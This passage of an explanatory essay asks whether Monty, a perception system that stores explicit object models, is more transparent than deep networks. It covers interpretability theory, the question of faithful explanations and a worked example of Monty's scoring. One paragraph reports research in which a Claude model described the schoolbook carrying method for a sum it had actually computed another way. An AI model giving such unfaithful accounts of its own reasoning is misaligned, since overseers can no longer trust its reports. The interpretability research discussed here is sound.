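# Are perception systems with explicit object models more transparent than deep networks?

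## The claim and the two kinds of system

In computing, object perception is the task of working out from sensor data which object is present and how it lies in space. Most systems today use deep neural networks, which learn from large collections of examples and store the result as millions of numerical settings. A smaller family of systems uses explicit object models, which are separate records of what is where on each known object. Some supporters of these systems argue in their favour that a person can inspect the record and follow how the system reached its answer, which is hard to do with a deep network. One current system with explicit object models is Monty, open-source software from the Thousand Brains Project, a non-profit group in California that bases its designs on a theory of the brain's cortex.

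### One mug, two systems

When Monty senses a coffee mug on a table, it never receives a picture of the whole mug. Its sensor module, the part that turns raw input into usable measurements, takes in one small patch at a time, such as 64 by 64 pixels from a zoomed-in view (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025, *Thousand-Brains Systems*). From that patch, the module works out where the centre point lies in space, which way the surface there faces and curves, and optionally its colour. Then the sensor moves and the process repeats. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Jeff Hawkins and Viviane Clay on the Thousand Brains Theory*, Hawkins, who founded the project, compares this to looking at the world through a straw. Each glimpse shows little, but anyone who keeps track of where the straw is pointing can still build up the whole shape.

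Suppose the patch has passed over the mug's side and then its handle. Someone who stopped Monty then could open the stored object model of the mug, which is a set of points. Each point has a location, a local orientation and some features sensed at that spot, such as colour or curvature. The points form the shape of a mug when plotted on a screen.

The same person could also print the list of hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a guess about which object is being sensed, its orientation, and the sensor's location on it. Each has an evidence value, a running score that every new observation raises or lowers. With invented numbers, the top of the list might read: mug, right way up, sensor near the top of the handle, 11.2; mug, upside down, sensor near the bottom of the handle, 10.9; pitcher, right way up, sensor near the top of the handle, 7.5. Unlike the label "mug" alone, this list shows that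 the evidence so far hardly separates the right way up from upside down. Checking whether the top end is open or closed would settle it. The Thousand Brains Project has built tools for inspecting hypotheses in this way. Its video presentation *Looking Inside Monty's "Brain"* (2025) shows interactive plots of single hypotheses, the path each one implies across an object, and the evidence as it changes over time.

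A vision transformer, a common type of deep network for images, takes in a picture of the same mug all at once and divides the picture into a grid of squares. In one standard configuration, the network turns each of 196 squares into a list of 768 numbers. Twelve layers of arithmetic then mix and transform these lists, and a last step produces a score for every category in the training labels. The final scores are easy to read. A person who stopped the network halfway could also read every number in it, about 150,000 after each layer, but none would carry a label such as "handle" or "upside down", and there would be no separate record of mugs to inspect. The network may well contain this information, but extracting it takes extra tools and some research.

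This contrast is slightly oversimplified because the two systems do somewhat different jobs. Monty has depth measurements as well as colour, and it has to report the mug's orientation, while an ordinary image classifier only has to name the mug.

### Reference frames, weights and activations

Monty's record is legible mostly because of its coordinates. A reference frame is a coordinate system for giving locations and orientations, and a pose is a thing's location and orientation relative to some reference frame. In a reference frame fixed to the mug, with its zero point at the centre of the base, the top of the handle might be 5 centimetres out and 8 centimetres up. Carrying the mug into another room changes its pose relative to the room, but those two numbers stay the same.

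Monty has one such reference frame for every object it has learned, plus a shared one, typically centred on the body that carries the sensors, which its parts use to exchange information. Scott Knudstrup, a researcher on the project, explains in the forum thread *About reference frames* that these are for now ordinary three-dimensional spaces with more or less arbitrary zero points, but that in principle a reference frame could be two-dimensional, or even a tree or graph that one can move around in. The Thousand Brains Project compares the learned models to CAD models, the geometric files engineers make on a computer, in its documentation. The comparison is apt for someone inspecting the models, at least while the spaces stay three-dimensional, because people can understand a picture of a three-dimensional model without the theory they might need to interpret a picture of an abstract graph.

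A neural network works on other lines. It is a large arrangement of simple units, and each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and puts the sum through a fixed function:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is a constant that training also sets, and a is the unit's activation. The weights normally stay fixed after training, while the activations are recomputed for every image. So the weights hold what the network has learned about mugs in general, and the activations hold what it has computed about this particular mug. Monty's object models and hypotheses separate general knowledge from conclusions about the current object in roughly the same way, which is why the two systems can be compared.

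Anyone with a deep network's file can print its weights, but one weight means very little alone. It sets how strongly one unit affects another, and the role of both units depends on thousands of other weights. The network also uses the same weight to process mugs, dogs and fire engines. Standard training rewards only correct outputs, so there is no pressure on a unit to represent one thing that people have a word for. Reordering the units within a layer, along with their connections, changes where the weights appear in the file but not how the network behaves, so a weight's position doesn't indicate anything about mugs. In Monty's model of a mug, a number's position identifies what it measures, such as the height of a point above the base.

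Researchers who study the insides of networks start from this difficulty. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a survey of attempts to reverse-engineer networks, points out that they do not naturally divide into parts that match their architecture, so studying them unit by unit or layer by layer may examine the wrong parts. Size makes it worse. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) write that with many billions of parameters (the weights and constants together), it becomes very challenging to relate a system's internal structure to its behaviour. Size is a separate problem from the lack of labels, though, and an explicit system with enough stored objects could have it too.

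### Where explicit object models come from

The idea of giving objects their own coordinates is much older than Monty. In the late 1970s, the vision scientist David Marr and his colleague Keith Nishihara argued that a description of shape used for recognition should have a coordinate system centred on the object, because a description centred on the viewer changes when the viewer moves.

Biederman (1987), in *Recognition-by-Components*, proposed that people recognise objects as arrangements of simple volumes, such as cylinders, blocks and cones, which he called geons. He thought about 36 geons were enough. The arrangement matters as much as the parts. An arc joined to the side of a cylinder makes a cup, while the same arc joined to the top makes a pail. Colour and texture are secondary in his account, and Monty also favours shape. Biederman was explaining human vision, not trying to make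 machines legible, but a description in geons is close to what a person would say when asked what a cup looks like.

The computer vision version is the structured generative model, which explains an image as the result of objects, lighting and a camera. Williams (2023), in *Structured Generative Models for Scene Understanding*, traces the approach back to work on scenes of simple blocks in the 1960s. Each object has its own variables for shape, texture and pose, and separate variables cover the lighting and the camera. Williams argues that this makes the representation interpretable and therefore editable. He contrasts it with image generators that hold a whole scene in a single list of numbers, where it can be hard to find which numbers to alter to change the colour of a bedspread. Image generators have since become good at making such edits on request. This weakens his point about editing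 more than his point about interpretability, since a model can carry out an instruction without anyone knowing which numbers produced the change. Williams would still use deep networks for particular jobs inside a structured model.

The object-centred coordinates in the Thousand Brains Theory come from neuroscience. Hawkins (2017), in *Have We Missed Half of What the Neocortex Does?*, proposed that the sensory regions of the neocortex process both the signal from the senses and a signal for where what is being sensed lies relative to the object. By combining the two as the sensors move, a single cortical column, a small unit repeated many thousands of times across the cortex, could learn complete models of objects. The theory is named after the many columns that each do this in parallel.

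Monty is the first implementation. It is named after Vernon Mountcastle, the neuroscientist who proposed that the cortex repeats one basic unit, the column. Monty's counterpart to the column is the learning module, which stores object models and uses them to recognise things. The Thousand Brains Project's *The Legend of Monty* (2025) begins its account in 2021.

Monty's approach also has precedents in robotics, which may be more useful to know about than its origins in neuroscience when judging transparency. A robot localising itself has to work out which of several known places it is in, and where in that place. Leadholm and colleagues point out that object recognition can take the same form, with the object as the place, and they credit earlier robotics researchers with the idea. The most similar earlier system stored large flat images of an object from positions on a sphere around it,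 whereas Monty stores points on the object itself. Roboticists were using lists of scored guesses about location well before anyone derived them from the cortex. The case for Monty's transparency therefore doesn't depend on the Thousand Brains Theory, because the stored points would be just as readable if the theory were wrong about brains.

### The claim and its premises

Yuille and Liu (2018) made an early version of the general claim in *Deep Nets*, an opinion paper on what deep networks have and have not done for vision. They favour compositional models, which build objects out of simpler parts according to a grammar. They write that such models are interpretable and can generate examples of what they represent, so in principle the models contain everything about the object. They argue that this makes the models easier to diagnose than "black box methods like Deep Nets", and hence harder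 to fool.

Yuille and Liu infer this from the form of the models and do not measure how long a diagnosis takes or how often it succeeds. Their main experimental evidence, that a compositional model recognized distorted letters far better than deep networks did, is about accuracy. Their inference that such models are "harder to fool" is also hard to reconcile with their concession, earlier in the same paper, that most other vision algorithms would be much easier to attack than deep networks. They acknowledge the main drawback of compositional models, that they are hard to learn. They wrote in 2018, before many of the current tools for interpreting networks existed. Their argument also does not fully apply to Monty, because the basic Monty model is a set of surface points and has no grammar of parts.

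*The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) makes a narrower claim about Monty. It says that storing objects as explicit three-dimensional graphs, meaning sets of points in space, makes the system easier to interpret and debug. It adds that Monty's designers kept its components simple partly for this reason, but that future components may be harder to interpret. This would mainly help a developer who wants to know why Monty mistook a mug for a pitcher. That benefit is more modest than transparency to the public or a regulator, and probably easier to deliver.

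Even in this form the claim bundles several things together, and they can fail separately. Spelled out, it needs four premises.

1. The stored knowledge is in a form that people can read. It would count against this if people who looked at an object model without its name could not tell what it was a model of, or could not work out from it which other objects the system would confuse it with.

2. The system lists its current guesses and scores them. The evidence against would be guesses that affect the result and appear nowhere on the list, or a list so long and so evenly scored that nobody could learn anything from it.

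3. These items, the object models and the scored hypotheses, produce the output. This would be in doubt if someone made a large change to the stored points or the evidence values behind an answer and the answer stayed the same, or if the answer changed while all of them stayed put.

4. People can use what they read. A trial would tell against it if people with access to the models and hypotheses found faults, or predicted errors, no better than people without that access.

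Monty's designers would expect its clearest advantage over deep networks to come from the premise that its hypotheses produce the output. Many explanations of deep networks are post-hoc. A separate method produces an account of the network's behaviour, and someone then has to check whether that account matches what the network computed. Monty's hypotheses are supposed to be the computation itself, so reading them should require no such check.

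All four premises could be true of Monty without making it more transparent than a deep network. Whether it is more transparent depends on how much researchers can learn about a vision transformer with current tools, and on whether the systems being compared can do the same things. A program that can only tell a mug from a bowl would satisfy all four premises.

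## What it means for a system to be transparent

Monty could be more transparent than a vision transformer in one sense of the word but not in another. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that machine-learning papers often called a model interpretable without defining the term, and that its meaning varied from paper to paper. He distinguished the main senses, which researchers still use to classify models.

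### Lipton's distinctions

A model is *simulatable* if a person can take an input and the model's settings and work through every calculation to the answer in a reasonable time. For example, anyone can apply in their head a rule for objects with handles that calls anything under 12 centimetres tall a mug and anything taller a pitcher. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but he thinks human limits keep the disagreement within a few orders of magnitude. He also suggests separating simulatability based on a model's size from simulatability based on the work needed for one answer, because size can grow much faster than that work.

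*Decomposability* requires every input, setting and calculation to have a meaning people can understand. The height threshold in the mug rule has such a meaning, and so does a step in a medical decision tree that picks out patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. A single weight in a deep network usually has no such meaning.

*Algorithmic transparency* has two meanings. Lipton applied the term to learning. For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single solution, even on unseen data. Nobody can guarantee this for a deep network. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) uses the term for the procedure that turns an input into an output. A person can understand how a system learns without understanding how it produces an output, and vice versa.

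A person can know a system's prediction procedure and still understand very little about how it works. A vision transformer's file gives every step of the arithmetic but not what the numbers represent. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, describe this gap using Marr's distinction between the task a system performs, the representations and steps it uses, and the medium that carries them out. The arithmetic gives only a trivial account of the representations and steps. A useful account would have to be something like "it compares the height of the handle with the heights it has stored".

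*Post-hoc explanation* adds an account of what a model did without changing the model. The account might be a sentence, a picture with the influential pixels highlighted, or a set of similar training examples. Lipton sees an advantage in this, because it doesn't require giving up accuracy. He adds that people are interpretable only in this way. They can give reasons for a decision, but the process that produced those reasons may differ from the one that produced the decision.

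### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches the computation that produced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn that researchers often confuse the two, and that an explanation that is only plausible may be worse than none when someone has to act on it.

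Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how one of the company's Claude models added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, in which one adds 6 and 9 and carries the 1. The description is clear and the method is valid, so a reader who checked the working would find no error, even though the network had computed the sum differently. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, and learned to do arithmetic separately.

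Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, break faithfulness down into conditions that researchers can check. Each stated step has to affect the answer, so a step fails if replacing it with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged. The answer has to depend on the stated reasons, not on an unmentioned hint. The explanation also has to include all the critical causes, though it need not list every calculation. They add that the reasoning should be sound, but concede that a model can itself reason badly. The concession seems right, because if Monty mistakes a mug for a pitcher, a faithful explanation has to reproduce that mistake.

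Neither people's approval of an explanation nor their success in using it can replace these checks. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain its answer. When the answer is right, it highlights random meaningful words, and when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation. People would do better with this system than without it, because the sensible-looking explanations go with the correct answers. But the highlighted words would have had nothing to do with how the system reached those answers. So even if developers found more faults when they could see Monty's hypotheses, this would not establish that the hypotheses produce its output.

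### Rudin's argument and the replies

If unfaithful explanations can pass for faithful ones, one option is to use a model that doesn't need a separate explanation. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that when the stakes are high, or someone has to troubleshoot the model, developers should build one that people can read.

Rudin's first premise is that opaque models are often no more accurate than transparent ones. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin compares it with three rules that an algorithm learned from data on Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. Their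 error rate is similar to that of COMPAS. She hypothesizes that this happens because limited data often allow many different models to do about equally well, and a large enough set of them probably includes a simple one.

Second, Rudin argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model cannot be completely faithful. If it were, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and the user may not know which. Even perfect agreement would not show that the explanation uses the same features as the model. Age and criminal history correlate with race in her data, so an explanation that cited race could predict a score quite well even if the score never used race. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this error when it fitted its own model to COMPAS and concluded that COMPAS depended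 on race.

Third, even a correct explanation may leave out too much. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Rudin shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. The maps show which parts of the image matter but not how the network uses them. Her last premise is that someone with an opaque model and a separate explanation has two models to troubleshoot.

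The second premise is too strong. "The network called this a mug because of the handle" could be true while leaving out nearly all the arithmetic, and Barez and colleagues count such an explanation as faithful if it gets the important causes right. Jacovi and Goldberg agree with Rudin that any approximation will fail somewhere, and conclude that researchers should measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task and range of inputs. One way is to erase the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important and see whether the output changes. By this standard, the explanation that cites race is still unfaithful, because it names the wrong cause. A similar test could reveal the error by changing only the recorded race and checking whether the score changes.

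Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, goes further and argues that approximate explanations can produce scientific knowledge if researchers state their limits and test the resulting hypotheses. He also reports results that favour Rudin. Theorists have proved that, for most reasonably complex models, finding explanations that are both readable and faithful is computationally intractable. Others have proved that some popular methods for ranking inputs by importance can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a network behaves. Researchers can therefore test explanations of opaque models, but many of those explanations may fail.

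Jacovi and Goldberg say that Rudin's alternative, inherently interpretable models, should also be tested, and they call inherent interpretability "a claim until proven otherwise". Their example is attention, a mechanism in language networks that assigns each word a weight when the network combines information. Many researchers treated these weights as a built-in explanation until experiments cast doubt on that view. The same caution applies to Monty, whose designers also say that its readable parts produce its output.

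The other main reply is that a readable model may be less accurate. Rudin's best evidence against this comes from data with meaningful columns, such as age and prior offences, and her case looks good for data of that kind. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier comparison as strong evidence against a trade-off on such data. Its own trials of 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets suggest a different drawback, since the methods that did the most to keep models small took much longer to train.

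Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains on raw pixel data such as images. She proposes a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, such as one bird's throat with another's, and adds up the similarities to choose a label. It was about as accurate as the networks it was built on. However, the network also learns what counts as similar, so a person can see which throat it matched but may not know why.

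A more common approach for images is the concept bottleneck, a network that scores named concepts such as "striped wings" and then chooses the label from those scores alone. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that this restriction often lowers accuracy. Some designers recover the lost accuracy by letting extra, unnamed information past the bottleneck, which defeats its purpose. The accuracy gap has been shrinking. *Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that its method trails two opaque baselines by 2.44% and 3.45%, and *AnyBottle* (2026) matches or exceeds the opaque network it learned from on six image datasets.

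Accuracy alone doesn't settle the matter in Rudin's favour, though. According to *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), a concept bottleneck can leak, meaning that its concept scores carry information their names don't describe. The network is then accurate and looks readable, but its explanations are unfaithful. Forcing each concept to a yes or no and training the two stages separately greatly reduces the leak but also significantly lowers accuracy.

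### Understanding a model and understanding the world

Someone can understand a model correctly and still be misled about what it models. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. Those patients did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A doctor who understood the model might still conclude that asthma protects people from pneumonia.

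Someone can also have a weaker grasp of their model than another person has of theirs, yet understand the behaviour being modelled better. Crook and Kästner give an example in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, replying to the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who argued that models of the brain can be intelligible or accurate but not both. In the example, a behaviour depends on five factors. Bob predicts it by adding up two numbers, which he does perfectly, but his predictions are poor. Alice uses a model with five inputs. She mixes up some of the multipliers and always forgets the fifth input, but she still predicts the behaviour better than Bob.

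Readable models can also conflict with each other. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that models which add up a separate curve for each input can be equally accurate but have visibly different curves. Someone who saw only one model might take its curves for facts about the world. Rudin sees this variety as an advantage because an expert can choose the most readable version, but that helps the expert understand the model rather than the world.

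The dispute about Monty mainly concerns understanding the model. Inspecting its object model of a mug shows what Monty has stored about the mug, not how the cortex stores information about mugs.

### Three hard cases

Crook and Kästner distinguish two reasons a model may be hard to understand: nobody has been given an explanation of it, or the available explanation is too complicated. Either problem can affect familiar "interpretable" models once they are large or their inputs lack names.

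| Model | Can a person work out one answer by hand? | Can a person take in the whole model? | Do the parts have readable meanings? | Is the learning procedure understood? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree with a million nodes | Yes, if the tree is balanced | No | Yes | Partly |
| Nearest-neighbour classifier with 100,000 photographs | No | No | Yes for the photographs, less so for the distances | Yes |
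| Linear model with 1,000 unnamed inputs | Yes, with a few hours to spare | No | No | Yes |

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines the next question. A balanced tree with about a million nodes has 20 levels, so it reaches an answer after 19 questions. A person could follow that path in a few minutes and see the actual reason for the answer. Reading the whole tree at one node per second would take 12 days nonstop, and the reader would still struggle to say which kinds of patients it handles badly. Billa and colleagues class decision trees as simulatable, which is fair for small ones, but Lipton thinks a deep enough tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. The usual learning method is easy to state, but a small change in the data can produce a completely different tree, so the learning procedure gets only a "partly".

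A nearest-neighbour classifier learns by storing every example. To label a new photograph, it finds the most similar stored one and copies its label. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* uses this as its example of a clear procedure, but no one could carry it out by hand. Comparing one colour photograph of 64 by 64 pixels with 100,000 stored ones takes over a billion subtractions. A person can still look at the nearest photograph, which is a faithful explanation of the label because without it the classifier would have used the next nearest. Researchers sometimes show similar examples for a deep network too, and the display may look identical, but there the explanation is post-hoc and its faithfulness needs testing. Even with a nearest-neighbour classifier, the reason a photograph came out nearest can remain obscure, because people don't judge whether two mugs look alike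 by adding up pixel differences.

The linear model is small by comparison. At ten seconds for each multiplication, working out one answer by hand takes a little under three hours. But the person doing the sums would learn only that input 417 has a weight of 2.3, not what input 417 is. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the senses as nested, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable. That looks wrong on Lipton's definitions, because anyone could work through a model with three unnamed inputs in a minute and still not know what the calculation was about. Naming the inputs would fix this without changing any numbers, which raises the question of how much of Monty's readability comes from its labels. Even when the inputs are named, their weights can be hard to interpret. Lipton points out that the weight on flu vaccination in a model of flu risk can be positive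 or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age.

### What an explicit object model could offer

An explicit object model could be decomposable, because its inputs and stored numbers all have known meanings. Its prediction procedure could also be clear in the stronger sense that Davies and Khakzar ask for, since a person can describe it as comparing what the sensor found with what the model has stored at that place. If the model learns mostly by adding points, its learning procedure could be almost as simple as a nearest-neighbour classifier's. Even then, the parts that a person can understand may not be the parts that produce the output.

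Simulatability depends on size. With 20 stored points and three hypotheses, someone with a calculator could check every step. With 100 objects of 2,000 points each, nobody could hold all 200,000 points in mind or repeat the whole search by hand. Every point would still have a readable location and orientation, just as every node in the million-node tree still has a readable question. A developer could find out why one hypothesis's evidence value rose when the sensor reached the handle, but might not know which of the other 99 objects the system was likely to confuse with the mug.

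## How Monty stores objects and weighs hypotheses

Monty's calculation starts with a message from the sensor module and ends with a comparison of scores, and the arithmetic in between is short.

### The message from the sensor module

Each message describes a single point, the one at the centre of the sensor's patch. Leadholm and colleagues write it as three items:

message = (x, R, n)

Here x is the point's location, in three coordinates, in the shared reference frame. R is the local orientation of the surface. Monty builds it from the surface normal, which points straight out of the surface, and the directions in which the surface curves most and least. The side of a mug curves most around the mug and least up and down, so R shows the direction of the mug's axis even though the patch is too small to show the whole mug. The last item, n, holds sensed features that don't depend on pose, such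 as colour and how sharply the surface curves. *The Thousand Brains Project* adds to these a confidence value and the identity of the sender.

The sensor module combines the direction of the surface relative to the camera with the camera's pose. If the camera swings round while it looks at the same spot on the mug, x and R stay the same, as animations in the Thousand Brains Project's *Reference Frame Transforms* illustrate. A simulator can supply the camera's pose without error, but a real robot has to estimate it, and any error in the estimate causes an error in x.

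A person can check a message against the world with a ruler and a protractor, for example by measuring whether a red surface is 40 centimetres ahead and faces left. Messages are this easy to read partly because they leave out most of the sensor's data. A patch of 64 by 64 pixels with colour and depth holds 16,384 numbers, and the message keeps fewer than 20. If the patch shows half of a printed logo, the only detail of the logo that the message keeps is the colour at the patch's centre. Users can also set a sensor module to send a message only when something has changed by more than a chosen amount, so the messages may record less than the camera saw.

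### Building an object model

In the main experiments with Monty, researchers give it the name and true orientation of each object during training. Let Q stand for that orientation, meaning the rotation that turns directions in the mug's own reference frame into directions in the shared one. When the sensor moves from one point to the next, the learning module subtracts the old location from the new one to get a movement v. It then undoes the mug's rotation and adds the result to its current location on the mug:

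new location on the mug = old location on the mug + Q⁻¹v

Sailors call this dead reckoning, and neuroscientists call it path integration. The starting location is arbitrary. At each stop, the module stores a point, with the local orientation also turned into the mug's frame. In the notation of the messages, the finished object model is:

object model = {(x₁, R₁, n₁), (x₂, R₂, n₂), …}

Leadholm and colleagues usually trained Monty on 14 orientations of each object, corresponding to the six faces and eight corners of a cube. Monty placed the points from all 14 in a single reference frame, with a constraint to stop the model from becoming too dense where the sensor repeatedly passed over the same area.

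Within one training session, Monty can add up movements without accumulating error. Each movement is the difference between successive locations, so the intermediate locations cancel and the sum is the current location minus the first one. A bad reading halfway through therefore misplaces only one point. A bad first reading, however, shifts every point from that session by the same amount relative to points from other sessions, which would appear in a plot as a doubled surface.

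Each stored point also comes from one observation. A developer who kept the training log and found a stray point beside the mug could look up when Monty stored it. The developer couldn't trace a single weight in a deep network this way, because training adjusts it slightly in response to a huge number of images.

However, a Monty system can hold more than one model of the same mug. The Thousand Brains Project's *Glossary* explains that each learning module stores its own set of objects and updates them independently. A system with five modules may therefore have five models of the mug to inspect, and they may differ.

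### The first observation

A hypothesis has four parts:

hypothesis = (m, Q, p, e)

Each hypothesis in Monty consists of an object, its orientation, the sensor's location on it and an evidence value. In the default version of Monty, the object and orientation stay fixed during a recognition attempt, while the location and evidence value change as the sensor moves.

Monty creates the hypotheses from the first message. It treats every stored point on every known object as a place where the sensor might be. For each one, it works out how the object would have to be turned for the stored surface direction to line up with the sensed one:

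Q = R(sensed) × R(stored)ᵀ

The raised T reverses a rotation, so the formula undoes the stored orientation and then applies the sensed one. Suppose the sensor finds a curved surface facing the viewer. The mug is in its training orientation if this surface is its front, and turned 180 degrees if it is its back. Because Monty calculates these orientations instead of choosing from ones it has seen, it can propose an orientation that never came up in training.

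One observation usually leaves two possible orientations of the object for each stored point. A line of greatest curvature has no front or back, so turning the object by 180 degrees about the surface normal gives an equally good fit. A flat surface or a sphere has no single direction of greatest curvature, so Monty samples several rotations about the normal. A mug with 2,000 stored points therefore starts with at least 4,000 hypotheses.

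Monty has set the orientation in each of these hypotheses to fit the sensed shape, so shape can't distinguish between them yet. At this step, only the other sensed features count, and they give each hypothesis between 0 and 1 point, according to the *Evidence Based Learning Module* page of the Thousand Brains Project's current Monty documentation.

Someone who printed the list at this stage could read all of its thousands of different orientations and still miss an error common to them all. The sensed orientation enters every calculation of Q, so if the sensor misjudged the surface by 10 degrees, every hypothesis is off by the same amount. The Thousand Brains Project's *Less Dependency on First Observation* acknowledges that noise or an obstructed view at the first step affects everything afterwards. By default, Monty also keeps the same list until the attempt ends, which the project's *Dynamic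 Adjustment of Hypothesis Space Size* describes as a limitation. Developers can switch to an alternative, already implemented, that samples new hypotheses during the attempt, according to the project's *Test Particle-Filter-Like Resampling of Hypothesis Space*.

### Movement and scoring

When the sensor moves, each hypothesis implies a different place on a different object. Monty calculates the new place with the same dead reckoning as in training, except that the orientation is now a guess:

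new p = old p + Q⁻¹v

*Reference Frame Transforms* gives the example of an object turned 90 degrees to the left. When the sensor moves from right to left, the location on the stored model moves from bottom to top. Two hypotheses that start at the same stored point but differ in orientation will therefore move in different directions on the model, which is how movement separates them.

Monty then looks for stored points near the new location and compares them with what the sensor found. *The Thousand Brains Project* gives the scoring rule, and the current documentation has the same numbers:

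- The match in shape, meaning the angles between sensed and stored surface directions, adds between −1 and 1. A perfect fit adds 1, and a surface facing the opposite way takes 1 off.
- If the model has no stored point near the location, the hypothesis loses 1.
- Other sensed features, such as colour, add between 0 and 1 and never subtract.

Each observation after the first therefore changes a hypothesis's evidence value by between −1 and 2:

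new e = old e + shape score + feature score

The 2025 paper by Leadholm and colleagues describes the change in evidence only as proportional to a "distance" between what Monty sensed and what it stored. Taken literally, this means worse matches would gain more evidence. The surrounding text makes clear that the opposite is intended, but a reader who wants to recalculate a score needs the documentation or the code.

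The search region is flatter on flat surfaces, so it extends further along a surface than away from it. When several stored points lie within the region, only the best match counts toward a hypothesis's score. Using one point per hypothesis makes the record easier to read, because a developer can identify the stored point responsible for each change in score. It also makes the scoring lenient, because an extra stored point nearby can raise the score if it matches better, while a poor match doesn't lower the score if there is a good one nearby.

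Colour can add evidence for a hypothesis but never subtract it, because the designers want Monty to recognise a blue mug after learning a red one. The documentation describes this goal as "only halfway achieved". The difference between scores determines the outcome, so a point awarded to the red mug for its colour puts every other hypothesis a point further behind.

### A mug or a soup can?

This example and its numbers are invented. Monty has stored models of two objects, a mug and a soup can, both red, 10 centimetres tall and 8 centimetres across. The mug's handle is on the right and reaches 7 centimetres from the central axis. The mug is standing on the table exactly as it did in training. Colour is the only sensed feature. Each location consists of three distances in centimetres from the centre of the base: right, away from the viewer, and up.

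The first observation falls on the front wall, halfway up. Monty would create thousands of hypotheses, but four are enough to show the method. All four place the sensor at the stored point (0, −4, 5) on the front of either the mug or the can. The 180-degree ambiguity gives two hypotheses for each object, one with it right way up and one with it upside down. The upside-down mug has its handle on the left. Only colour counts so far, and the can's stored red is slightly closer to the sensed colour, so the can's hypotheses get 0.9 and the mug's get 0.8.

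The sensor then moves up 3 centimetres. If the object is right way up, the sensor should now be at (0, −4, 8). If it is upside down, the sensor has moved towards the base in the stored model, from (0, −4, 5) to (0, −4, 2). Under all four hypotheses, the stored model has a wall at the sensor's new position. The mug flares a little near its rim, which gives the correct hypothesis a shape score of 0.9 and the others 0.8. The can's label is paler towards both ends, so colour adds only 0.4 for the can, compared with 0.8 for the mug.

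For the third observation, the sensor moves 7 centimetres right, 4 back and 2.5 down to the outermost part of the handle. For the mug right way up, this movement leads to (7, 0, 5.5), where the model has part of the handle, and the match adds 0.9 for shape and 0.8 for colour. For the upside-down mug, undoing the rotation turns the movement into 7 left, 4 back and 2.5 up, which leads to (−7, 0, 4.5), in empty space on the side without a handle. The can has nothing stored at either place. The upside-down mug and the two can hypotheses each lose 1.

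| Hypothesis | After observation 1 (front wall) | After observation 2 (higher up the wall) | After observation 3 (handle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug, right way up | 0.8 | 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.8 = 2.5 | 2.5 + 0.9 + 0.8 = 4.2 |
| Mug, upside down | 0.8 | 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.4 | 2.4 − 1 = 1.4 |
| Soup can, right way up | 0.9 | 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 2.1 | 2.1 − 1 = 1.1 |
| Soup can, upside down | 0.9 | 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 2.1 | 2.1 − 1 = 1.1 |
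| Cut-off at 20% below the leader | 0.72 | 2.0 | 3.36 |

The last row shows the stopping rule. Leadholm and colleagues write it as

e(leader) − θ > e(every other hypothesis)

where θ is a margin that the user can vary. In the documentation, the user sets the margin as a percentage of the leader's evidence value. With 20%, Monty stops when no other hypothesis has more than 80% of the leader's score. After the second observation, all four are still above the cut-off of 2.0. After the third, only the mug right way up is above 3.36, and Monty reports a mug in that orientation.

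If no stored object has a hypothesis with positive evidence, Monty classifies the object as unknown and starts a new model. In the experiments by Leadholm and colleagues, if Monty reaches its step limit, for example 500 steps, it reports the object with the most evidence. The answer "mug" can therefore mean that the mug won clearly or that it was only slightly ahead when the steps ran out, and a reader who sees only the answer can't tell which.

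The two soup-can rows have identical scores throughout, which raises a different problem. If the object had been a can with the same label whichever way up it stood, both scores would have kept rising equally, and Monty could not have chosen between the hypotheses. Monty therefore tracks which orientations are still above the cut-off. If they all belong to one object and the set barely changes for enough steps in a row, Monty classifies them as symmetric and stops. Leadholm and colleagues use symmetry to mean "poses that cannot be distinguished by sensorimotor exploration of an object". The Thousand Brains Project's video of Monty's hypotheses includes a plot of this situation, with the remaining hypotheses arranged around an object's axis.

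### Where the sensor looks next

Monty can choose a movement like the one to the handle because its learning module can propose a goal state, a target pose for the sensor. The module takes the leading object and the second most likely object, and places their models in the same space using its best guesses about location and orientation. For every point on the leading object, it finds the distance to the nearest point on the other one. It then chooses the point for which this distance is greatest:

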